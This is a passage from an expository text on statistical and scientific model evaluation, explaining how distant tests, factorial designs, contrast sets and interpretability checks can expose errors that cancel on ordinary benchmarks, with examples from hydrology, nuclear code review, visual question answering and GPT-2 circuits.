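A linear model with true coefficients (2, 1) and a rival with swapped coefficients (1, 2) make predictions that differ by x₁ − x₂. To test the swapped model, an evaluator can multiply each of its errors by x₁ − x₂, add up the products and divide by √Δ, where Δ is the sum of the squared differences. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so does the result. Its average would be 0 if the swapped model were right, but with true coefficients of (2, 1) it is √Δ away from 0. A test at the 5% level rejects the swapped model if the result is more than 1.96 from 0. For an 80% chance of rejection, √Δ must be 1.96 + 0.84 =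 2.80, so Δ must be about 7.8.

| Test cases | Squared difference per case | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with an input correlation of 0.99 | 0.02 on average | About 392 |
| Uncorrelated inputs | 2 on average | About 4 |
| Inputs of 1 and −1 | 4 | 2 |
| Inputs of 4 and 4 | 0 | No number is enough |

The formula only separates rival models that someone has thought of. A model with coefficients of 3 and 2 correctly predicts 1 for the inputs 1 and −1, so the best test for the swapped model would miss its error, though two ordinary cases would usually expose it. A distant test therefore complements the ordinary held-out test but can't replace it.

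The full criterion of Atkinson and Fedorov also requires refitting the second model to the first model's predictions on the chosen inputs and counting only the difference that remains. For the simple machine, which loses work to friction, the straight line with β = 0.565 misses the real output by 1.32 at an effort of 10. That is over five times the noise, so a single measurement would show the error. But refitting the line to β = 0.433 would match that measurement exactly. Showing that no straight line through the origin is right requires measurements at two or more efforts. Four at an effort of 3 and four at 10 would be enough for 80% power. Refitting belongs in the design if the question is whether a type of model can be right. For a particular trained system with fixed parameters, the simple sum is enough.

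#### Covering the range evenly

Evaluators often spread test cases evenly over the whole range of inputs, which can waste nearly all of them. Atkinson and Bogacka compared designs for choosing between two models of how a drug slows down an enzyme. A design typical of the field used 121 combinations of two concentrations, evenly spaced from 0 to 100. It was 1 to 3% as efficient as the best design, so it would need roughly 30 to 90 times as many measurements for the same power. The best design used four combinations, all with a drug concentration below 4, and about half of its measurements were at one of them.

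The best inputs in that example depend on the parameter values one assumes, even though the experiment is supposed to reveal them. *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination based on nominal confidence sets* (2017) similarly objects that designers have had to assume which model is true before running the experiment that should settle it. This problem doesn't arise with two fixed models, because the squared difference between their predictions is the same whichever model is right.

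The formula also does not account for the risk of using extreme inputs. Inputs of 10 and −10 would separate the swapped coefficients even better than 1 and −1, but the true relation may be different that far from familiar conditions. An unfamiliar combination of ordinary values is safer if it separates the rivals well enough.

### Wet years and dry years

Hydrologists have tested models on contrasting conditions since the 1980s, usually without making new measurements. Their models predict river flow from rainfall, and people want to use them for droughts, changed climates and rivers without gauges. Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, proposed four tests matched to the difficulty of the intended task.

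| Test | Calibrate the model on | Test it on |
|---|---|---|
| Split-sample | One part of a river's record | Another part |
| Proxy-basin | One river basin | A similar basin nearby |
| Differential split-sample | Wet years | Dry years, and the reverse |
| Proxy-basin differential split-sample | Wet years in one basin | Dry years in another, and the reverse |

To see what the differential split-sample test adds, suppose that soil, plants and evaporation take the first 500 mm of a year's rain and the rest reaches the river. A model assumes instead that a fixed share of the rain reaches the river, and calibrating it on years with about 1,200 mm of rain gives a share of 58%. Its two faults are that it omits the initial loss and sends too little of the remaining rain to the river. In other wet years, with 1,100 or 1,300 mm of rain, its predictions are off by only about 40 mm of flow. In a dry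 year with 800 mm of rain, it predicts 467 mm of flow, but the true figure is 300 mm.

In the reverse test, a model calibrated on the 800 mm years learns a share of 38% and predicts 450 mm for a year with 1,200 mm of rain, but the true value is 700 mm. The errors in the two tests have opposite signs, so averaging them would again hide part of the fault.

Splitting by condition takes no more work than splitting at random, and it works for any dataset that records the condition. But the driest year on record may be milder than the drought of interest, and dry years are often hot as well, so a failure doesn't identify rainfall as the cause. A failure also doesn't prove that the model's form is wrong, because several parameter sets may fit the wet years equally well and calibration may have picked one that does badly in dry years. Klemeš called success a necessary but not a sufficient condition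 for an adequate model.

*Operational validation and intercomparison of different types of hydrological models* applied a version of the scheme to three catchments in Zimbabwe. Its three models ranged from one that treats a catchment as a single unit to one that simulates the physics of water across the landscape.

### Testing the parts and the whole

The dry-year test checks only the final output. When companies use computer programs to simulate nuclear accidents, regulators also want to know whether the steps behind the output are right. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews these programs, and its guide for reviewers, *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), calls for tests at two levels. A separate-effects test isolates one physical process, such as heat transfer from hot metal to steam, and shows how accurately the program handles it. An integral test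 uses an experimental facility that reproduces many processes together, usually at reduced scale, and shows whether the program gets their interactions right.

One program simulated a reactor accident in which a large pipe breaks and emergency pumps refill the core with water. It made a good prediction of the peak temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel during refilling, but it was wrong about how much of the core was filled with steam, an important influence on that temperature. According to the NRC, such compensating errors often indicate that developers tuned the program to an integral experiment. Its reviewers therefore compare the program's predictions with every important quantity that the experimenters measured, not just the main result. Records from real power plants are usually too coarse for this, so they serve only as supporting evidence.

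The developers must run all the tests on one frozen version of the program, because even a small change can affect results that seem unrelated to it. The tests must also use the same settings as the accident calculations and cover the full range of conditions that the accident would produce.

When the reactor maker Westinghouse sought approval for a method of analyzing accidents based on its program WCOBRA/TRAC, a review published by the NRC listed possible compensating errors among the concerns. Fineman, Atwood and colleagues (1996) devote a chapter of *Westinghouse Code Qualification Document for Best Estimate Loss of Coolant Accident Analysis* to the company's analysis of these errors. The analysis used laboratory tests of film boiling, in which a layer of steam insulates hot metal from the water, as well as large tests of the combined process. Fineman, Atwood and colleagues recommended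 approval with some restrictions. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1996) had earlier asked for more attention to several technical details, and in April 1996 it was satisfied with the response.

Neither level of testing can replace the other. If the courier's distance program reports miles and its driving-time program expects kilometres, each can pass its own tests and the two can still fail when combined. The same approach works for an AI system that searches documents and then writes an answer. An evaluator can check the search against documents already known to be relevant, check the writing with the right documents supplied, and then test the two together.

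### Changing one factor, or several

When an evaluator controls the inputs, the simplest design is to start from an ordinary case and change one factor at a time. The AIMIP organisers did this when they warmed the sea and left everything else unchanged. This design measures the response to each factor directly, so the evaluator can tell which input caused a wrong response, but it can't show how factors act together.

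Suppose rain adds 10 minutes to a delivery and rush hour adds 10, but the two together add 30 because the roads jam. A model that predicts 10 extra minutes for each and 20 for both passes tests that start from a dry, quiet afternoon and add only rain or only rush hour. A factorial design tests all four combinations of weather and traffic, which shows that the model's prediction is 10 minutes too short for a rainy rush hour.

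Factorial designs also use noisy measurements more efficiently, because every measurement contributes to the estimate of every effect. With two factors whose effects add, four measurements determine both effects as precisely as six measurements that change one factor at a time.

The number of combinations doubles with each two-level factor, so testing every combination of ten factors takes 1,024 cases. Experimenters often run a balanced fraction of them instead, but a fraction can fail to separate offsetting errors. Take three factors, each coded as −1 or 1, and test only the four combinations in which x₃ = x₁x₂. Suppose a model's coefficient for x₃ is 1 too high and the model omits an x₁x₂ interaction whose true coefficient is 1. Its error is x₃ − x₁x₂, which is zero in all four cases. In the four untested combinations, the error is 2 or −2. Anyone who uses a fraction should therefore work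 out which errors could cancel in it and decide whether any of them is plausible.

### Contrast sets

Researchers can't easily increase or decrease one factor in a photograph or a paragraph, but they can edit the photograph or paragraph to make a contrast set. A contrast set is a small group of nearly identical test items with different correct answers. Researchers change an existing item just enough to change its correct answer, then check that the new answer is right. The system gets credit for the set only if it answers every item correctly.

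In visual question answering, for example, a program answers a question about a picture. The dataset VQA v2 pairs each question with two pictures that give it different answers. The table compares three imaginary programs on yes-or-no questions paired in this way.

| Program | Single answers correct | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the question alone | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 25% |
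| Uses the picture properly for half of the pairs and ignores it for the rest | 75% | 50% |

Contrast sets can detect offsetting errors because they measure how a model's predictions respond to a change in input. In the linear example, the true model, the swapped model and a model with coefficients of 3 and 0 all predict 3 for inputs of 1 and 1. If only the second input changes, to −1, their predictions become 1, −1 and 3. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) recommend contrast sets for future benchmarks because they test a model near the boundary between two answers and show whether its decision changes when the picture or question does.

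If the editors of a contrast set usually reverse an answer by inserting "not", a model can learn to react to that word. The set also covers only the changes its writers thought of, and because its items stay close to familiar ones, it does not test how a model handles very different ones.

### Leaving out a whole source

Another way to break a misleading correlation is to keep an entire hospital, camera or dataset out of training, as Fomin did with each collection of prompts in turn. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers in X-ray images, because pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others. A random split puts every hospital's markers in both the training and test data, so the detector does well. A detector trained without a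 hospital's images cannot have learned how common pneumonia is there.

The number of sources limits what such a test can establish. Ten thousand images from one new hospital give a precise estimate of accuracy at that hospital but little evidence about accuracy at another. If the sources share a fault, such as the same labelling habit, none of the splits will reveal it. A score can also drop because the relation between inputs and labels has changed, for example through different labelling guidelines. Reporting each source separately at least keeps a gain on one from cancelling a loss on another.

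Developers also need cases for choosing settings, and those should not come from the source used for the final test. They can leave out a second source for this purpose.

### Relations between outputs

Sometimes the true answers for unusual inputs are unavailable, but a tester can still specify how two of a model's outputs should relate. Software testers call this a metamorphic relation. For example, rotating a chess position without pawns should not change its evaluation, and adding an irrelevant clause about small kiwis to an arithmetic problem should not change the total.

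The courier's model fails such a test. Two separate 5 km deliveries should take longer than one 10 km delivery, because the driver has to load and hand over twice. The model allows 5 minutes per kilometre and nothing for loading, so it predicts 25 minutes for each short trip and 50 for the long one. The equal totals show that something is missing from the model, without anyone having to time a delivery.

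Passing would have been weaker evidence, because a model can pass with the wrong driving time. A model with the correct 10 minutes for loading and the wrong 5 minutes per kilometre predicts 70 minutes for the two short trips and 60 for the long one. The 10-minute difference is correct because the driving error is the same in both totals and cancels.

Physical simulations offer many such relations, because mass, momentum and energy are conserved. NRC reviewers check that a program's numerical solution conserves them, since the numerical method can violate conservation even when the underlying equations satisfy it. A balance can also hold when the amounts on both sides are wrong, as it did in the emulators with an energy correction. Combining relations that involve different quantities makes a wrong result less likely to satisfy them all.

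### What to report

Whichever design an evaluator chooses, the report should keep the signs of the errors. For each slice, a subset of test cases that share a stated property, it should give the mean signed error and the spread around it. The NRC asks for the same two figures, which it calls bias and deviation. In the river example, the slices would be wet and dry years. The property that defines a slice must be known before the outcome, because selecting cases by their outcomes can make a perfect forecast look biased.

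The stated uncertainty should allow for cases that aren't independent. Suppose a test of storm forecasts has 200 grid cells, 20 from each of 10 storms, and errors within the same storm have a correlation of 0.5. For m cases per group and a correlation of ρ within groups, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

which is 10.5 here. The 200 cells are worth only about 19 independent cases, so the usual error bar would be too narrow by a factor of 3.2. If ρ is unknown, the evaluator can resample whole storms instead of single cells and see how much the result varies. Training adds another source of variation. Teney and colleagues observe that few researchers repeat their experiments with different random seeds, even when the gain they report is no larger than the variation between seeds.

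Scores also need a simple baseline for comparison. Hydrologists commonly use the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

efficiency = 1 − (model's squared error / squared error of always predicting the average flow)

A model that does no better than the average scores 0, but the average is easy to beat when a river's flow is changing. Gelfan and Millionshchikova (2018) replaced the average with baselines that follow the trend when they tested a model of the Selenga River with a modified version of Klemeš's test. Researchers should also tune a baseline as carefully as their own method, because a poorly tuned baseline can make a method look better than it is.

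The evaluator should decide what counts as failure before running the test. The NRC expects the documents for each test to state the acceptance criteria, with quantitative support where possible, and requires total uncertainty to be smaller than the safety margin. A courier firm that promises delivery within a 15-minute window could base its failure threshold on that promise.

A pass means little unless readers know how large an error the test could have detected. With 100 ordinary cases at a correlation of 0.99, the test has a power of only 29%, so it would fail to reject the swapped coefficients about seven times in ten. A firm that reported only "no significant error" would mislead readers.

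### How researchers spoiled a distant test

Programs for visual question answering often guess the answer from the wording of the question. Most questions that begin "Is there a" are answered "yes", so a program can do well on them without using the picture. In 2018 researchers built a benchmark called VQA-CP, for "changing priors", to penalise such guessing. They sorted the questions of VQA v2 into 65 types by their opening words, grouped them by type and answer, and assigned whole groups to training or testing. As a result, answers that were common for a question type in training tended to be rare in testing.

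Scores on VQA-CP rose steadily, but Teney and colleagues found three practices that made them unreliable as evidence of generalization:

- Most methods exploited the way the benchmark's makers had built it, for example by steering programs away from the answers that were common in training.
- VQA-CP had no official validation set, so almost all researchers chose settings or decided when to stop training by looking at the test score.
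- To check that a method still worked on familiar questions, researchers trained a second copy on VQA v2 and tested that copy instead.

The first practice works because the proportions of answers in training are nearly reversed in the test. If 80% of the answers to a type of question are yes in training and 20% are yes in the test, a model that guesses without looking at the picture is right 32% of the time if it uses the training proportions and 68% of the time if it reverses them.

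Teney and colleagues tried this and other deliberately simple methods. The table shows accuracy on yes-or-no questions. The first column of results comes from 8,000 questions they held out of the VQA-CP training data, so it measures the same trained program as the second.

| Method | Familiar questions | VQA-CP test | Retrained and tested on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard neural network | 79.5% | 43.0% | 77.7% |
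| Random guesses in the training proportions | 70.1% | 25.9% | 65.6% |
| Random guesses in inverse proportions | 55.4% | 83.3% | 64.1% |
| Standard network with its first choice struck out | 44.1% | 82.4% | 48.2% |
| Standard network with a penalty for answers that need no picture | 64.2% | 83.9% | 76.5% |

The best published method in the comparison scored 72.8% on these test questions, lower than random guesses in inverse proportions. The last row shows the harm done by the third practice. The penalty lowered the program's score on familiar questions by 15 points, but the usual check, which uses a copy retrained on VQA v2, shows a loss of only about 1 point. Answers in VQA v2 are more balanced, so steering a program away from common answers has less effect there.

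The last row also illustrates the second practice, because Teney and colleagues deliberately chose the penalty strength that gave the best overall test score. That score rose from 38.8% to 55.4%, above the 52.0% of the best published method. Nearly all of the gain came from yes-or-no and number questions. On the remaining questions, which have many possible answers and are hard to guess, accuracy rose from 44.0% to 44.2%. A weaker penalty raised it to 46.0% but lowered accuracy on familiar questions of the same kind by about 2 points, so the penalty had some value that the overall score obscured.

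To remedy the three practices, they recommend that researchers test the same trained program on familiar and distant questions, choose its settings without the test set, and concentrate on questions that are hard to guess. They also recommend that new benchmarks provide several splits that differ in the kind and degree of change, so that a trick that works on one fails on the others.

Some later benchmarks make the first two practices harder. ARC Prize, for example, keeps the games for its official ARC-AGI-3 scores largely hidden. Choosing settings fairly is still difficult, because a validation set drawn from familiar data usually contains the same misleading link as the training data. Delzer and Bender criticise earlier studies of correction methods for using validation sets with plenty of cases that break the link, though developers in fields such as medicine rarely have many such cases.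 In their comparison, the link persisted in the validation data, and too few cases broke it to choose settings reliably. With five such cases, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of 22 percentage points, which is too large to tell a method that works from one that doesn't.

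## From a failed test to the faulty part

Suppose the courier's model predicts 100 minutes for a 20 km trip and the logged time is 70. The model has failed the test, but that alone doesn't show that two errors had been cancelling out on shorter trips. The driver might have started the clock late or met unusually light traffic.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in 1906. A prediction never follows from one hypothesis alone, because it also depends on assumptions about the instruments and the conditions of the experiment. If H is the hypothesis and A₁ to Aₖ are the assumptions, a failed prediction shows only that

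H ∧ A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₖ

is false. At least one of the statements must be wrong, but the failure doesn't show which.

### Rival explanations

| Explanation | How it could apply to the 20 km trip | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference | The clock started late | A separate clock agrees with the model |
| Unpredictable outcome | Traffic happened to be light | Over many such trips, the errors average about zero |
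| Missing structure | Long trips use faster roads, which the model's formula can't express | No parameter values fit short and long trips together |
| A single error with no partner | The model wrongly adds 30 minutes to every trip over 15 km | Correcting it does not harm the benchmark score |
| Offsetting errors | Driving time is too high and loading time is missing | Correcting one of them alone makes the benchmark score worse |

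Several of these can be true at once, as with the simple machine's missing friction and low value of β.

An evaluator can check whether the distant cases were predictable by looking for a method that predicted them. If another model or a simple baseline does well with the same inputs, bad luck doesn't explain the failure. If every method fails, the cases may still have been predictable, because the methods may all share a fault.

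### Diagnostic steps

The investigation should start by repeating the failed test with new cases, a second reference and, if possible, a newly trained copy of the model. An error that keeps the same sign and size each time is unlikely to come from chance or a faulty reference.

The investigator can then split the error by component. On the 20 km trip, the errors of +40 minutes for driving and −10 minutes for loading add up to the total error of +30 minutes. A remainder would point to a component that nobody had listed. Separate-effects tests of nuclear reactor simulation programs serve the same purpose.

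Replacing one component with a known-correct one shows how much that component matters to the final result. A correct component is often hard to get, since having one would already have solved the problem. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) used people instead. It studied a system that captions photographs in three stages, by detecting what is in the picture, generating sentences and ranking them. People corrected the output of a stage by hand, and the researchers recorded how the final caption changed. The researchers warn that blame is hard to assign in such systems because the components depend on each other and improving one doesn't always improve the caption.

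If the components aren't accessible, the investigator can start from a familiar case that the model gets right and change one input at a time toward the case it gets wrong. The step where the error appears identifies the input involved. When inputs interact, the input identified can depend on the order of the changes, so trying more than one order is worthwhile.

The last step is to refit the model to near and far cases together. The fit to both should improve if the model has the right form, but if the model is missing structure, improving one fit worsens the other. For example, refitting the simple machine's straight line to the output at an effort of 10 makes its prediction at an effort of 4 too low by 0.43.

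### The telltale sign of an offset

Two models both predict 100 minutes for the 20 km trip. Model A is the courier's model. Model B has the correct times for driving and loading, but it wrongly adds 30 minutes to trips over 15 km.

| Model | Mean absolute error at 4, 5 and 6 km | Signed error at 20 km |
|---|---|---|
| A as trained | 1.3 | +30 |
| A with loading corrected | 10 | +40 |
| A with driving corrected | 10 | −10 |
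| A with both corrected | 0 | 0 |
| B as trained | 0 | +30 |
| B with the extra 30 minutes removed | 0 | 0 |

Both models have the same distant failure, and we can distinguish them only by correcting them. Correcting either part of model A on its own makes the score on short trips more than seven times worse, whereas correcting model B leaves it unchanged. In general, if two errors contribute a and b to a prediction, correcting the first leaves an error of b, so the prediction gets worse whenever |b| is greater than |a + b|.

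Correcting only the driving time also reduces the error at 20 km from 30 minutes to 10. A team that accepts only changes that improve the benchmark score would reject this correction and the one to loading, so it would keep both errors indefinitely.

A worse score after a correction is strong evidence of an offset but not proof. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, studied systems in which one machine-learned model feeds another. They call an update a self-defeating improvement if it makes one model better but a later model worse, even after the later model has learned from the new output. Opposite errors in two models that feed a third can cause this, but Wu and colleagues also describe causes that involve no offset:

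- The later model is too simple to use the better output, for example because it can only separate two classes with a straight line.
- The later model would need more training examples than it has.
- The earlier model's score rewards the wrong thing. An image model that gets better at telling cats from dogs may lose the details that a later model needs to tell breeds apart.

Correcting the suspected partner as well helps to separate these cases. If the score ends up better than it was before either correction, as it does for model A, the two errors were probably offsetting each other.

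A repair can also lower a model's score on familiar data by removing a misleading cue. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) worked with a classifier that told land birds from water birds partly by the background. The method blurs each training picture, flags those for which the model's answer changes, and gives the flagged pictures more weight in a second round of training. Accuracy on water birds over land rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, and overall test accuracy rose from 85.8% to 88.9%. But accuracy on land birds over land, by far the most common combination in training, fell from 99.7% to 97.8%. When the four combinations of bird and background are weighted by their frequency in training, overall accuracy falls from 97.0% to 96.0%. The repair would therefore have lowered the score on a held-out test with that mix, although no second error had been offsetting the cue. The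 evidence is thin, since Kumar used one dataset and trained each version once.

### Warming the sea one patch at a time

Van Loon, Rugenstein and Barnes (2025), in *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns*, changed one input at a time on a large scale. They tested three versions of the Ai2 emulator to see how the planet's energy balance at the top of the atmosphere responds when the sea warms in one place. Satellites measure the balance but can't isolate this response, because greenhouse gases and aerosols also alter the balance.

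The researchers divided the world's oceans into 109 patches. They ran each emulator with one patch up to 2 K warmer than normal and everything else unchanged, then with the same patch up to 2 K colder. Each run lasted 12 simulated years. They averaged the last ten and used the results to map how strongly the global energy balance responds to the temperature at each place.

The map from ACE2-ERA5, the version trained on reanalysis data, resembled the average map from five physical models. Warming the western tropical Pacific made the planet lose more energy because it increased low cloud further east, which reflects sunlight. Warming the subtropical eastern Pacific had the opposite effect because it thinned out that cloud. Local responses were weaker than in the physical models, but nobody knows the true map, so the physical models aren't necessarily closer to it.

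The map did worse when Van Loon and colleagues used it to reconstruct the past. They multiplied each place's response gⱼ by its observed temperature change Tⱼ and its share aⱼ of the ice-free ocean, then added up the results:

change in energy balance ≈ Σ aⱼ · gⱼ · Tⱼ

As the sea warmed, the planet should have lost more energy to space. The ACE2-ERA5 reconstruction showed no such trend, and it varied too little from year to year.

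The follow-up checks implicated several of the assumptions behind this prediction:

- **The emulator.** When it received the observed sea temperatures directly, it still failed to match ERA5's yearly energy balance, even for 1940 to 1995, which was in its training data.
- **The training data.** ERA5 itself lacks the correct trend in the energy balance, so a perfect imitation of ERA5 would lack it too.
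- **The method.** Maps based only on warmed patches mostly gave the expected trend and maps based only on cooled patches mostly gave the reverse, even for the physical models. Simply adding up local responses may therefore be a poor approximation.

Another version, ACE-FV3, may contain offsetting errors. Its map was noisy and had the wrong sign in places such as the subtropical eastern Pacific, yet in one comparison its reconstruction was close to those of the physical models. Van Loon and colleagues suggest that competing biases in the map may have cancelled in the sum. This would happen if the response was too high in one region and too low in another, and both had warmed by similar amounts. They also found unrealistic changes from decade to decade in the reconstruction.

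They expect emulators will need to conserve energy to make accurate predictions. Conserving energy may be necessary, but it isn't sufficient, since Clark and colleagues' emulator still adjusted too quickly when they tried an energy correction.

### Claims about the inside of a network

Splitting an error by component requires knowing what each component does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out for trained neural networks. They often propose a circuit, a small part of the network that they believe carries out a particular task. To test it, they ablate (disable) everything outside the circuit, for example by replacing each outside component's output with its average over many inputs, and check whether the network still behaves as before. They usually summarise the result as an average, which can hide offsetting errors.

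Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a related test. An explanation of how a network does a task implies that some of the network's internal values don't matter for that task and could be replaced with values from other inputs. Causal scrubbing makes all these replacements and checks whether the network's behaviour stays the same, usually by comparing the average loss before and after.

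Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tried the method on small programs whose workings they knew. One program adds up a list of numbers but always gives a total 2 too high. The last number in the list is either 1 or −1. They tested the false explanation that the program ignores this last number by swapping it for the last number of another list.

| Last number | Number swapped in | Share of cases | Absolute error before | Absolute error after |
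|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or −1 | The same | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 25% | 2 | 4 |
| Average | | | 2 | 2 |

The average error doesn't change, so the false explanation passes. Squaring the errors would have exposed it here, because their average would have risen from 4 to 6. But squaring doesn't help in the other example, where a program returns the first of two bits and the false explanation is that it returns the second. The correct answer is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they don't, and the average error, squared or not, is 0.5 both before and after the swaps.

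Neither program performs perfectly, so the swaps can improve some answers and spoil others. Scheurer and colleagues make no claim about how often this happens in trained networks and recommend examining individual cases.

Commenters also proposed taking the absolute change in loss for each case before averaging. This gives 1 for the adding program and 0.5 for the other, so it detects both false explanations. Others suggested looking for the permitted swaps that harm performance most. Scheurer and colleagues agreed that such a worst-case test would avoid the problem in their examples, but thought it might be less informative about how wrong an explanation is.

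There was also disagreement about what an explanation should cover. One commenter defended averages, arguing that researchers may only want to know why a model does well overall, and that an explanation shouldn't lose marks for leaving out random interference. A critic replied that a part with no net effect on one distribution may help or harm the model on another. The critic's argument is stronger for detecting offsetting errors, because investigators need to find the parts whose effects cancel on the benchmark.

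#### Circuits that are right on average

Later work found a similar problem in a trained language model. GPT-2 usually completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary", and researchers had proposed a circuit for choosing the name. They measured the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. The circuit alone preserved 87% of the average gap.

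In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that the circuit preserved far more than 100% of the gap on some individual prompts and favoured the wrong name on others. They warn that a circuit with such varied results may have a good average partly because very high and very low scores offset each other. The most extreme values, in the tens of thousands of percent, may mean little, since the percentage can become huge when the full model's gap is close to zero.

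The score also depended on the ablation method, such as whether the researchers disabled whole components or only the connections between them. Duhem's problem applies here too, because a low score may be due to the circuit or to the way it was tested. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) adds that when a circuit does badly on a new version of its task, the new version may simply be harder for the model.

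*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, September 2026) examined the prompts that GPT-2 gets wrong. The original circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model answered correctly, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the rest of the model's errors, the circuit chose the right name, so it couldn't explain them. Overall agreement is still about 98.8% because the model errs on fewer than 1% of prompts. The disagreements are diluted by the many correct answers rather than cancelled by opposite errors, but the remedy is again to report the two groups separately.

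Zhang, Geng and colleagues then restored some components that the circuit had left out, at 63 combinations of component and position in the sentence. On new prompts, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Biasing the original circuit toward the wrong name raised the share of reproduced errors to only 20.4%. In 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors, replacing information about the object in the sentence with information about a snack restored the right name. The omitted components evidently let the object influence the choice of name. The detailed study covers one circuit in a small, old model, so it doesn't show how common such omissions are.

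An explanation of a component can also be correct only for inputs similar to the training data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model in whose training data every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to these male doctors could represent "doctor" or "male". Tests on similar data cannot distinguish the two, but tests on sentences about female doctors and men in other jobs could.

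### Repair and its risks

Once investigators find offsetting errors, the safest repair is to correct both parts using evidence from outside the distant test. The courier firm can time the loading and measure driving speeds separately. The 20 km trips can then still serve as an independent check on the repaired model.

Refitting to the distant cases is easier, but it can replace one offset with another. Suppose someone adds a curved term to the simple machine's model and chooses both coefficients to match the real output at efforts of 4 and 10. The result is

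y = 0.6139x − 0.01806x²

| Effort | Real output | Original line | Refitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.17 | 2.26 | 2.17 |
| 10 | 4.33 | 5.65 | 4.33 |
| 20 | 6.50 | 11.30 | 5.06 |
| 40 | 8.67 | 22.60 | −4.33 |

Near and far cases have both improved, and the curve stays within 0.05 of the truth at every effort up to 10. But its first coefficient is still below the true value of 0.65, and the curved term, which has the wrong form for friction, offsets that error. At an effort of 40, the model predicts negative work. Improvement on both near and far cases is therefore necessary for a good repair but not sufficient, and only a test even farther out would reveal the new offsetting errors.

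Refitting also means that the test is no longer independent, as happened with the glacial climate after the revision of CESM2. The same applies to any repair that developers choose by its score on distant cases, including masked training. If they have enough distant cases, they can use some for diagnosis and hold back the rest until the repair is finished. The two sets should contain different kinds of cases, since a repair that merely fits one kind would also do well on more cases of that kind.

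Climate modellers face this choice regularly. Van Loon and colleagues, citing a 2017 account of model tuning by Hourdin and others, note that modellers commonly tune physical models to give a realistic energy balance at the top of the atmosphere. The developers of one American model, for instance, adjusted its atmosphere until the balance was close to zero in a long simulation of the pre-industrial climate. Such tuning is reasonable because a simulated planet that keeps gaining or losing energy will drift away from the climate it should represent.

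After such tuning, a correct balance is no longer evidence that the model's parts are right. If its clouds reflect 3 watts per square metre too much sunlight and the planet emits too little heat by the same amount, the net balance is still zero. Checking reflected sunlight and emitted heat separately would expose both errors, unless the modellers had tuned those as well. Outsiders can judge which checks are still independent only if developers publish what they tuned and which data they used.
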